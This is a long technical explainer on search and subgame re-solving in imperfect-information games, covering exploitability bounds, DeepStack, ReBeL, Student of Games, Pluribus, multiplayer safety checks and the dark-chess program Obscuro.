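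Even safe re-solving accumulates errors. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, prove a bound on exploitability for a program that re-solves to the end of the game as play proceeds. The bound contains a term that grows with the number of times the program re-solves. As computing time increases, exploitability approaches zero in proportion to one over the square root of that time. More time would not bring Modicum's exploitability to zero in the same way, because extra computation cannot add a missing continuation to the menu or correct a wrong value at the depth limit.

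### What a usable bound would need

A useful guarantee would have to refer to quantities that researchers can measure for the program they have built. For a search from the beginning of the game, it could take the form

exploitability ≤ v − c + δ + e + r.

Here v is the value of the game, c is the value the search computed, δ (the coverage gap) is the most the opponent can gain by leaving the menu, e is the largest error in the stored values, and r is the amount by which later searches increase what a best response can win. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors+ example with only Rock and Paper on the menu, c is 0.4, δ is 2, and v, e and r are all 0. The formula gives 1.6, which is exactly what an opponent wins by playing Scissors.

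Measuring δ requires computing a best response that isn't restricted to the menu. Brown and colleagues estimate that in a large game, computing a best response takes about a thousandth as much work as computing an equilibrium. A program's designers could therefore test a menu, at least within a reduced game.

To estimate e, the reviewer who saw no real bounds suggested measuring the errors of Modicum's neural-network version on positions held back from training. That would give an average error, but an opponent who knows the program's weaknesses can steer play toward the positions with the largest errors. Even on average, the network was not very accurate. Brown and colleagues report a Huber loss of 0.03, with values expressed as fractions of the pot. Under the usual definition, this corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the pot, some of which may be noise in the training data.

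Kubíček and colleagues (2023) point out that an existing bound for depth-limited search also covers their method, SePoT. The bound depends on how far the values are from optimal, and this distance includes errors from an imperfect blueprint and a limited menu. The bound is informative only if someone can measure that distance.

Safe re-solving with accurate entry values would keep r at zero or below, apart from solver error. If a program uses unsafe solving at any point, its designers need some other way to limit r.

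In small games, researchers can calculate exploitability directly, so they don't need a bound. In larger games they still rely on matches. When Kubíček and colleagues tested repeated depth-limited search in Goofspiel and Liar's Dice in January 2026, they reported each method's win rate against whichever of the other methods did best against it, which they call "a very limited approximation of exploitability". A program could also check each new strategy after computing it. Li and Huang (2026) do this in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, using best responses inside the subgame.

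## What are the alternatives to offering the opponent a choice of continuations?

Offering a choice of continuations gives each position several values because no single value is right against every strategy. DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games instead use values that depend on what the players currently believe about each other's cards, and recalculate them whenever those beliefs change. Some newer methods, including the one used by the Stratego program Ataraxos, adjust a neural network's strategy directly during play, without building a game tree.

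### Values that depend on beliefs

In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, suppose the player has secretly chosen Rock, Paper or Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and the opponent knows these probabilities but not the choice. The position is then worth

V(r, p, s) = min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p)

to the player, where the three terms are the average results against Rock, Paper and Scissors. Always choosing Scissors gives −2, choosing each move a third of the time gives −1/3, and the equilibrium mixture gives 0, the maximum. A search that looks one move ahead and maximises V therefore finds the equilibrium, whereas a search with three fixed zeros could not.

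In poker, the beliefs are two lists of probabilities, called ranges, one for each player's possible private hands. The evaluation function takes both ranges, the shared cards and the size of the pot. It returns a separate value for every hand each player might hold, because CFR uses these values to update its regrets.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the network's input with a three-card poker game in which the first player has just checked. The input consists of the public history, which is just "check", and two probability distributions over the three cards. The network needs the distributions because the position has no definite value without them.

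### Why these values are well defined

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) justifies such values by turning a card game into one without hidden information. Each player receives one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. In the altered version, only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, players announce 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card. The referee draws an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the 104 probabilities that describe both players' possible cards.

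The two versions are strategically identical if everyone knows both players' strategies in the original. In the referee's version, neither player knows anything the other doesn't, so each position has a definite value, as in chess. Such a position consists of the public history and both players' ranges, and is called a public belief state.

The value of a belief state is unique, but the values of individual hands may not be. In the earlier example of a $1,000 bet into a $1,000 pot, suppose exactly a third of the bets are bluffs. The caller then does equally well calling with any probability c. A winning hand is worth 1,000 + 1,000c dollars to the bettor, and a bluff is worth 1,000 − 2,000c. The average over all bets is $1,000 for every c. If bluffs become slightly more common, the caller should always call, and a bluff loses $1,000. If they become slightly rarer, the caller should always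 fold, and a bluff wins $1,000. A solver that adjusts the bluffing rate therefore needs new hand values after each adjustment.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, a program needs the ranges for the whole public state. For any two positions in the same public state, they construct a game in which changing the probability of one position changes the value of the other.

### DeepStack: re-solving at every decision

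DeepStack never stores a strategy for the whole game. It keeps its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what that hand should be able to earn. It plays as follows:

1. When it has to act, it builds a Resolving gadget game from the current position, using the stored limits as the alternative payoffs.
2. It runs CFR, usually for 1,000 iterations. In the first two betting rounds, the search stops at the end of the round, and a neural network supplies values for the ranges on each iteration.
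3. It chooses an action, updates its own range with Bayes' rule, and takes new limits for the opponent's hands from the solution. It then discards the strategy.
4. When the opponent acts, it leaves both lists unchanged and solves again from the new position.

DeepStack doesn't need to round an unfamiliar bet to a familiar one, because the stored lists don't depend on which bet the opponent made.

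If the network's error is less than ε and each search runs T iterations of CFR, the theorem in *DeepStack* limits exploitability to less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Longer searches shrink only the second term, while reducing the first takes a better network. The bound restricts neither player to a blueprint or a menu after the depth limit, because the values represent equilibrium play for whatever ranges arise.

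DeepStack's theorem requires the search to include every legal action. DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, and the paper acknowledges that this voids the theorem. The depth limit alone would have left up to 10^17 decision points. Leaving out the other bet sizes reduced them to about 10^7, which one graphics card could handle in under five seconds.

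DeepStack also departed from strictly safe re-solving when it acted first in a betting round. Its gadget forced the opponent to enter the subgame 90% of the time with a hand drawn from an estimated range, in order to speed up solving. If the estimate is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

In late 2016, DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 486 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, after a correction for luck. The professionals were not specialists in heads-up play, and only 11 finished their 3,000 hands. Local best response, which had won thousands of mbb per hand from older programs, lost to DeepStack in every configuration tested. DeepStack therefore seems to lack the flaws that made those programs so exploitable, though this test can give only a lower bound on exploitability.

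### Values for positions a player could have entered

Kovařík and colleagues show that it is not always enough for the values to match some equilibrium of the rest of the game, given how both players have acted so far. Their example is a game in which a player can "do nothing" or "go mad".

The player and the opponent each choose heads or tails. The player wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, with a tiny bonus when both choose heads. Afterwards, the player can do nothing or go mad, which means giving the opponent 1,000 points. A sensible player chooses heads about half the time and then always does nothing.

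Suppose a search stops after the coins are chosen. Its value function gives the values that would result if the player did nothing after any choice that has positive probability under the current strategy, but made the mistake of going mad after any other choice. These values are consistent with an equilibrium of the remaining game, because a mistake in a position that never arises doesn't lower the player's expected payoff.

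CFR starts with both players choosing heads and tails equally often, so the values are sensible at first. The bonus then leads the player to choose heads every time, and the opponent responds with tails. The player now loses 1 point per game and should switch to tails. But the current strategy never chooses tails, so the value function gives the value of tails as if the player would act irrationally afterwards. It values matching the opponent's tails at −999 instead of +1. The player therefore keeps choosing heads, and the search settles on a strategy that loses almost every game to an opponent who chooses tails.

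To prevent this, the values must also be correct at positions a player could have reached by acting differently, given what chance and the other player do. Kovařík and colleagues prove that depth-limited CFR approaches an equilibrium when it uses such values. One way to get them is to solve the rest of the game, then replace each player's strategy with a best response at the positions that player could have reached but didn't. CFR does this automatically when suitably applied, because it adjusts the strategy to improve play at every information set a player could reach by changing only their own actions.

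Even with the flawed values, if both players' strategies before the limit form a solution of the depth-limited game, they are part of an equilibrium of the full game. But CFR compares actions one at a time and needs accurate values for the ones it isn't currently choosing.

### ReBeL: learning values through self-play

DeepStack's designers trained its main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to learning to evaluate Go positions by placing stones on the board at random, because most of the situations would never occur in real play. Their program, ReBeL, generates its training examples through self-play. It solves a depth-limited subgame with its current network, records the values as training data, moves to a belief state at the edge of the subgame, and repeats.

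In a version of hold'em where betting starts in the third round, ReBeL trained through self-play was about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the full game. A network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. In three other games, however, Kovařík and colleagues trained networks on random situations and found strategies with low exploitability.

A program playing a real opponent doesn't know that opponent's strategy, so it can't be sure of its beliefs. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, suppose the second player calculates that the first player chooses Rock 40.2% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 19.8%. The best reply to those beliefs is always to play Paper, which loses 2 points per round to Scissors.

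Instead of using a gadget, ReBeL stops its search at a randomly chosen iteration of CFR and assumes that both players follow their strategies from that iteration. If the equilibrium plays Rock 40% of the time, a single search may return "always Rock", as long as 40% of searches do so. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues prove that ReBeL's average strategy approximates an equilibrium, with a bound that depends on the network's error and the number of iterations. The search has to use the same algorithm as in training, and the theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games.

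In hold'em, ReBeL considered at most nine actions at a time and added the opponent's actual bet if it was missing. It still searched a reduced game, so the theorem doesn't rule out losses from other bets the search left out.

### Student of Games: growing the search tree

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science Advances* in 2023) presents a program that uses the same method for games with and without hidden information. DeepStack searches to a fixed depth, whereas Student of Games starts with a small tree and alternates between running CFR on it and adding new positions. Its network estimates values and identifies promising actions, which helps direct the tree's growth. When information is hidden, the program adds all the actions in its model at a new position, because good play may require mixing several of them.

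It uses safe re-solving both in play and in training. If it re-solves D times in a game, its exploitability is at most

(5D + 2) × (Fε + NU√(A/T)),

where F is the largest number of public states at the edge of the tree, ε is the error in their values, N is the largest number of information sets inside the tree, U is the largest difference in value between strategies, A is the largest number of actions and T is the number of iterations.

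This version gives the constants that DeepStack's theorem left unspecified, but they can be very large. With five re-solves, 1,000 public states at the edge and an error of 1 mbb in each, the first term alone is 27,000 mbb per hand, 36 times what a player loses by always folding. The theorem proves that the method approaches perfect play as the errors shrink and computation increases, but not that a particular trained program is hard to exploit.

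Schmid and colleagues therefore also measured exploitability directly in Leduc hold'em and on a small map of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position is usually hidden. More training and longer searches both reduced exploitability. On the full Scotland Yard map, Student of Games won 55% of games against the previous best program, though it used 400 simulations per search and its opponent used 10 million. In hold'em, it considered only four or five actions at each decision, so the guarantee did not cover the bets it left out.

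The table gives the programs' winnings in mbb per hand with approximate 95% margins of error. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues reported standard deviations, which are doubled here.

| Program | Against Slumbot | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2017) | not reported | not reported | 383 ± 219 |
| Modicum (2018) | 11 ± 9 | 6 ± 5 | not reported |
| ReBeL (2020) | 45 ± 10 | 9 ± 8 | 881 ± 188 |
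| Student of Games | 7 ± 3 | not reported | 434 ± 9 |

Local best response could only fold or call against Student of Games but could also bet against the other two, so the last column can't be used to rank the programs. ReBeL also beat Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had faced Libratus, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands. Libratus had beaten him by 29 mbb per hand, but both results have wide margins of error.

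GTO Wizard AI's 2022 win over Slumbot was far larger than any of these. Li and Huang's 2026 desktop solver needs far less hardware than ReBeL, which used up to 128 machines with eight GPUs each to generate its training data.

### The case for menus in 2018

When Brown and colleagues introduced Modicum, they argued that belief-based values cost too much for games like poker. They compared its menus with DeepStack's approach:

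| | Modicum's menus | DeepStack's belief-based values |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers into the network | 34 | more than 2,000 |
| Numbers out | 4 | more than 1,000 |
| Evaluations of each position per search | 1 | about 500 |
| Core hours of preparation | under 1,000 | more than 1,000,000 |

Belief-based values must be evaluated repeatedly because the ranges change on every iteration of CFR. This requirement rules out versions of CFR that sample the game and may change the strategy millions of times in one search.

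Preparation takes more computation because the network has to be trained to predict the results of equilibrium play for every possible pair of ranges, while Modicum only had to estimate how a few continuations do against one fixed strategy.

The first three rows exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Modicum's network evaluates one position, with both players' cards specified, while DeepStack's returns values for every hand at once. After three shared cards, there are about 1.3 million possible pairs of private hands, so a single DeepStack evaluation covers many of Modicum's positions. The difference in computation used for preparation is more meaningful.

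Brown and colleagues also acknowledged several advantages of belief-based values. These values don't require a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, so they suit programs that learn from scratch. In poker, the network's input can usually omit the exact sequence of bets, because the pot and the ranges contain everything that matters. Making the values more precise doesn't slow the search, whereas each continuation added to the opponent's menu does.

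ReBeL used the first of these advantages two years later. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the method of offering a choice of continuations does not search during training, so it needs a strong blueprint from elsewhere. ReBeL did better than Modicum against Slumbot, but the two programs differed in too many ways to attribute the improvement to belief-based values alone.

### Matrix-valued states against weak opponents

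Pluribus let both players choose a continuation at the depth limit. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý call the resulting tables of values matrix-valued states, and in 2025 they used these tables to exploit opponents who make mistakes after the limit. Belief-based values normally assume that both sides will play well after the limit, so a search that relies on them can't plan to profit from such mistakes.

In the $1,000 betting example, suppose the searching player is the bettor and the search stops just before the bet. The bettor may bet every time or use the equilibrium strategy. The bettor's average is:

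| | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor always bets | $1,000 | $500 |
| Bettor uses the equilibrium strategy | $750 | $750 |

With equilibrium values, this position is worth $750, so the search would choose another line of play worth $900. If there is good reason to think that the caller always folds, the program should choose this position and always bet. To limit the risk, it could assume that the caller folds with probability q and otherwise plays the best reply in the table. Always betting is then worth 500 + 500q dollars, which exceeds $900 when q is above 0.8.

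The method restricts both players to the listed continuations. In experiments with poker and Battleships, it more than doubled winnings against opponents whose mistakes came after the depth limit. If the lists contained every pure continuation, the shortened game would be equivalent to the full one. Short lists don't guarantee this, as the Leduc hold'em test with two continuations showed.

### Adjusting a network during play

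All of these searches have to work through an explicit game tree. In Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can start in about 10^33 arrangements, too many to list. Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues presented in 2025, plays Stratego at a superhuman level without listing them all. According to Kubicek and colleagues, it samples hidden arrangements that fit its observations, estimates how well each action would do, and makes one small adjustment to its strategy.

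The adjustment imitates one step of the kind of training that produced the network, an idea known as update equivalence. This training raises the probability of actions that do better than the alternatives. One common form penalises changes from a reference strategy. With fixed value estimates, the best new strategy multiplies each action's old probability by e^(q/η), where q is the action's estimated value and η is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and one has an estimated value 0.2 higher, its probability rises to 73% when η = 0.2 but only to 55% when η = 1.

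A single update doesn't account for how the opponent might respond to the change, and it can make the strategy more exploitable. Its step size limits how far the strategy can move, and so how much better or more exploitable it can become.

Kubicek and colleagues' test-time training, presented in August 2026, keeps updating the network on the current subgame and re-estimates the values as both players' strategies change. Each sampled game runs to its end, so there is no depth limit, and the modelled opponent isn't restricted to a fixed set of continuations. To limit exploitability, the method uses either a gadget, whose guarantee holds only if the training converges, or a penalty for moving away from the blueprint.

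The bound given earlier for this penalty, ε + R√(4ε/η), comes from a limit on how far the strategies can move. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new strategies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε/η. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on how much the probabilities change, and multiplying that limit by the largest payoff, R, bounds the extra loss. The researchers used η = 0.2, which raises the bound in the earlier example from 0.21 to about 0.46.

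The proof also assumes that the penalty applies to complete plans or sequences of actions, but in practice it applies to the network's choices at each information set.

Test-time training won over 80% of Battleship games against the blueprint, on 7×7 and 10×10 boards with 10 or 30 seconds per decision. The single-update method gained only a little. Kubicek and colleagues had adapted it to spend the extra time on better value estimates and ran it on their own networks, so they did not test Ataraxos itself.

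The program had to restore the blueprint after every game because changes made for one subgame affected play elsewhere through the shared network. The researchers left out a depth limit so that errors in estimated values wouldn't obscure the results. They suggest adding one to speed up training in long games.

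## Do the guarantees hold with more players or with little public information?

The guarantees for safe re-solving and depth-limited search apply to two-player games in which one player wins whatever the other loses, so they don't extend to six-player poker. Safe re-solving also accounts for every position that the players' shared knowledge allows. In heads-up hold'em this means at most 1.6 million combinations of private cards, but in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, there are far too many positions to list.

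### What changes with a third player

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choose the same side, nobody gains or loses points. Otherwise, the odd one out loses 2 points and the other two gain 1 each. "Everyone chooses heads" is an equilibrium, because a player who switched would lose 2 points, and so is "everyone chooses tails". But a player who follows the heads equilibrium loses 2 points if the other two follow the tails equilibrium.

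Safe re-solving also stops working. Against a single opponent, a program can limit its losses by ensuring that the opponent can't earn more than before. With two opponents, one may lose what the other gains. Li and Huang show this with a game in which A is the searching player, B may stay or switch, and C makes no decisions. Each cell gives the payoffs of A, B and C in that order.

| | B stays | B switches |
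|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old action | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A takes the new action | 0, −1, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |

In the blueprint, A plays the old action, B stays, and no player could gain by deviating. A solver may return the new action instead, because it also earns A 0 as long as B stays. But staying now loses B a point to C, so B would do better to switch and earn 0. That is the same as B earns under the blueprint, so a safety check on B alone would not detect a problem. Once B switches, however, A loses a point to C. A's worst possible result has fallen from 0 to −1, and the only sign of this is that C now earns an extra point.

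### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019 without any such guarantee. Each player still in the hand chooses among four continuation strategies at the depth limit, so there are 16 combinations with two players left, 64 with three and 4,096 with all six.

At the start of a search, Pluribus weights each combination of hands by how likely all the players were to reach that point with those cards. According to Li and Huang, unsafe solving uses the same weights, so Pluribus shares its weakness against opponents who have played differently from what the weights assume.

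In a two-player zero-sum game, a complete menu and exact values would be enough to recover an equilibrium strategy. No such theorem covers six players, and the heads-or-tails game shows that even an exact equilibrium strategy could lose. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore how well it played. Kubíček and colleagues describe its play as superhuman and say that re-solving during play was the main factor.

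### Checking a new strategy after computing it

In November 2026, Li and Huang proved the first safety theorem for re-solving with three or more independent players. It concerns the best-response gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone while everyone else keeps to their strategy. If a program changes one player's strategy inside a subgame, the gap rises by at most

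A + ε + M + Θ.

- A, the unrealised value, is how much more the searching player could have earned against the blueprint opponents by changing only its play in the subgame.
- ε, the solve error, is the part of A that the new strategy fails to collect.
- M is the total of the opponents' gains. For each opponent, it measures how much more a best response to the new strategy could earn in the subgame than the blueprint gave them, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players lead there.
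- Θ, the structural tax, limits how much the players' combined payoff can change. It is zero whenever the payoffs always add up to the same total, as they do in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.

In the three-player example, A, ε and Θ are all 0. B contributes 0 to M and C contributes 1, so the limit is 1. The gap rises by exactly 1, because B can now gain a point by switching.

In the proof, a player's possible gain from deviating is the value of their best response minus what they currently earn. The new strategy can raise the value of an opponent's best response by at most that opponent's share of M, and it can also reduce what the opponent currently earns. If the total payoff is constant, other players must receive what that opponent loses. The searching player receives A − ε, and M already includes anything that goes to another opponent. If the total can change, Θ covers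 the discrepancy.

A rise in the gap does not always hurt the searching player. In a two-player example, also from Li and Huang, the opponent can end the game and take 1 point from the searcher, or play on and let the searcher choose between 0 and a win of 1 point. In the blueprint, the opponent plays on and the searcher chooses 0. Correcting the searcher's mistake raises the gap from 1 to 2, because the opponent now gives up 2 points by playing on, where before it gave up 1. The searcher's worst result is a loss of 1 point in either case.

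### How often re-solving raised the gap

Li and Huang tested three ways of re-solving in three-player versions of Leduc hold'em and Kuhn poker, which has one card per player and a single betting round. Their blueprints ranged from poor to nearly exact. They accepted an update if the calculated limit on the rise in the gap was at most 0.02 antes, and counted it as harmful if the gap actually rose by more than that.

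| Method of re-solving | Kuhn: harmful | Kuhn: accepted | Leduc: harmful | Leduc: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint opponents | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Standard Resolving gadget | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| The gadget with hands weighted as in Pluribus | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The check rejected every harmful update. The highest rates of harm, 80% and 12%, come from a method that ignores safety and exploits the blueprint opponents. With the standard gadget, the check also rejected many harmless updates, about 30% of the total in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc.

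The gadget's own figures can't replace the check. What an opponent could earn with a given card depends on how likely all the other players were to reach that point, but the standard gadget includes only chance and the searching player, leaving out the remaining opponents. In one Kuhn example with a gap of only 0.0014, it indicated that two opponents could gain 0.46 and 0.74 antes with particular cards, although the searcher's strategy had not changed. The correct figures were 0.093 and 0.003. Each opponent needs different weights, and none of the four sets that Li and Huang tried worked for everyone at once.

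If an update fails the check, the program keeps the blueprint. The check does not help it find one that would pass, so the time spent solving is wasted. In six-player Kuhn poker, a typical gadget solution took 170 minutes to compute and 27 seconds to check. An alternative that takes little computation is to move only part of the way to the new strategy. In three-player Kuhn, moving a quarter of the way reduced the share of harmful updates from 29% to 2%, but kept only about a quarter of the average gain.

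The theorem covers subgames that run to the end of the game. With a depth limit, an opponent's best response may not be among the continuation strategies the search considers, so the check could underestimate the opponents' gains. Li and Huang call this the main open problem. They suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus, but it cannot certify a search that stops early until someone solves this problem. If a program re-solves several times in a hand, the limits for each step also add up.

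Even a gap of zero would not limit what the program can lose, because the gap is calculated with only one player deviating. When everyone chooses heads in the earlier example, the gap is zero, yet a player who keeps choosing heads loses 2 points if both opponents switch to tails.

### When very little is common knowledge

Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, is a two-player game with hidden information. Each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the opposing king. When the program Obscuro moved, it typically had about 17,000 possible positions to consider, few enough to list. But a subgame can't split an information set, so the subgame must also include positions that the player can rule out but the opponent can't.

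A number game shows how far this can spread. Chance picks a whole number from 1 to 100. The player learns half of it, rounded down, and the opponent learns half of the next number up, also rounded down. If the number is 50, both learn 25, so the player knows it is 50 or 51 and the opponent knows it is 49 or 50. But the player has to allow for 51, in which case the opponent would be considering 51 and 52. At 52, the player would in turn be considering 52 and 53. Continuing this way links all 100 numbers. Each player has narrowed the number down to two, but their common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end) doesn't rule out any number.

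In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) show that a chain of nine such links connects two apparently unrelated chess positions, each after two moves by both sides. They also construct a case in which common knowledge allows at least 4 × 10^18 positions. Six-player hold'em has about 1.5 × 10^18 possible deals, but they note that Pluribus could avoid listing them with shortcuts that work only in poker.

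### Searching only the nearby positions

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) had already proposed a solution called knowledge-limited subgame solving. In the number game, a player who knows that the number is 50 or 51 calculates new strategies only for those two cases. The opponent might also be considering 49 or 52, so the search includes these numbers but keeps the player's blueprint strategy for them. The results at 49 and 52 then depend only on the opponent's actions, and the program can add them to the payoffs without searching further. The program ignores the other 96 numbers.

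This can make a good blueprint much worse. Suppose chance again picks a number from 1 to 100, but now the player learns it exactly and the opponent learns nothing about it. Both then choose heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins an average of 0.04 points per game.

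If the number is 7, the search freezes the player's strategy for the other 99 numbers. Choosing tails every time at 7 would reduce the overall share of heads only to 51.48%, so the search recommends it. The same happens at every other number, because each search tries to correct the whole imbalance by itself. The program therefore always chooses tails, and an opponent who does the same wins 1 point per game, 25 times as much as before.

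Zhang and Sandholm give three ways to get some protection:

- The program can save each new strategy in the blueprint but play the current game from the old one. In the example, after it has searched at three different numbers, the blueprint chooses heads 50.44% of the time overall. A fourth search needs to choose tails only 92% of the time at its number to reach exactly 50%, and later searches have nothing left to correct. The blueprint's exploitability never rises, but the program has to store every solution and can't use one in the game for which it was computed.
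- It can limit where it searches, so that it never re-solves two of its own information sets that the opponent might confuse. Here the opponent can't distinguish any of the 100 numbers, so the program would search only 1% of the time and otherwise follow the blueprint. This lowers exploitability only from 0.04 to about 0.03.
- If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, searching everywhere produces a strategy that no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit. An opponent who wants to exploit it has to risk being exploited in return. The example shows why a nearly exact equilibrium is not enough.

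In small games, this kind of overcorrection was rare. Zhang and Sandholm forced their blueprints to spread a quarter of their probability evenly over all actions, which creates the kind of repeated mistake that should cause overcorrection. With payoffs between −1 and 1, searching at every information set still reduced exploitability from 0.0124 to 0.0015 in Kuhn poker and from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's Dice. Exploitability rose in only one of the ten games, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. That game was a toy version of Matching Pennies in which chance first picks a number from 1 to 100.

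### Obscuro

The 2021 dark chess program based on this method lost 9–1 to the world's top-rated player. Its 2025 successor, Obscuro, no longer freezes the player's strategy at positions that only the opponent considers possible. In the original number game, it would recalculate the player's strategy at 49 and 52 as well as at 50 and 51. In the version where the opponent learns nothing, it would recalculate all 100 together and so avoid the overcorrection. When the chain of possible beliefs is longer, Obscuro still leaves out positions that could matter, so Zhang and Sandholm claim no worst-case guarantee.

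Unfreezing these strategies also helps with bluffing, since a bluff depends on what the player would have done in other positions. Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game. It starts from the strategy it calculated on its previous move, which may be poor several moves ahead, so freezing that strategy would preserve any mistakes in it.

On each move, Obscuro updates its list of possible positions and keeps the relevant part of its previous search tree. If that leaves fewer than 256 positions, it adds random ones from the list. At these added positions, it assumes that the opponent knows exactly where every piece is. It then runs a variant of CFR on the tree while growing it, a method adapted from Student of Games.

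Obscuro gives each position at the edge of the tree a single value from Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine that assumes both players can see the whole board. The depth-limit examples showed that single values are not enough in theory. Zhang and Sandholm had argued that a deeper search should make up for this, because each extra move gives the opponent more ways to respond within the tree. Obscuro looks about eleven moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves. For games less like ordinary chess, Zhang and Sandholm suggest adding continuation strategies.

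The table gives Obscuro's results, with draws counting as half a win.

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked human player | 20 | 80% |
| Obscuro with frozen strategies | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Obscuro without limits on randomising | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Obscuro with a simple evaluation of positions | 1,000 | 81.9% |

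Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16–4. Two equally strong players would produce a result that lopsided only about 1% of the time, but after just 20 games, Obscuro's long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The match was also a weak test of whether someone could learn to exploit Obscuro, because its opponent had only one night to study the first ten games.

Limiting randomisation made more difference than unfreezing the strategies. Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and plays only the most likely one when its calculation suggests that it can't guarantee a result as good as it expected before the turn. This makes the program more predictable, just as deleting unlikely actions from its blueprint does for Libratus. Zhang and Sandholm note that an opponent who could predict every move would essentially be playing ordinary chess, with full knowledge of the board. They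 have not measured Obscuro's exploitability, and its safety is hard even to define because it never has a strategy for the whole game.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm's test-time training also re-solves an unfrozen, knowledge-limited subgame. They note that the gadget's guarantee needs extra conditions in such a subgame. But the penalty for moving away from the blueprint still limits how far the strategies can change, even if the subgame leaves out some of what common knowledge allows.

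### Restricting the opponent

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023) extended the original frozen method in *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* and proved their version safe. According to Zhang and Sandholm, this version requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every opposing strategy, whereas ordinary safe re-solving only limits what the opponent's best response can earn.

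The stricter condition can rule out any improvement. In the example where the blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time, the program loses 0.04 points per game to an opponent who always chooses heads, but wins 0.04 from one who always chooses tails. Choosing heads less often would reduce the winnings and choosing it more often would increase the losses, so the program has to keep the 52%. Zhang and Sandholm did not use this method in Obscuro because it keeps the strategy too close to a poor blueprint and removes positions the program needs for planning long bluffs.

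Liu and colleagues also introduced opponent-limited subgame solving, which handles larger games by restricting the opponent's strategies to make subgames smaller. They report that it significantly improved play in a two-player version of Mahjong that was too large for methods based on common knowledge. As with missing bets, a real opponent can still use the strategies that the model leaves out.
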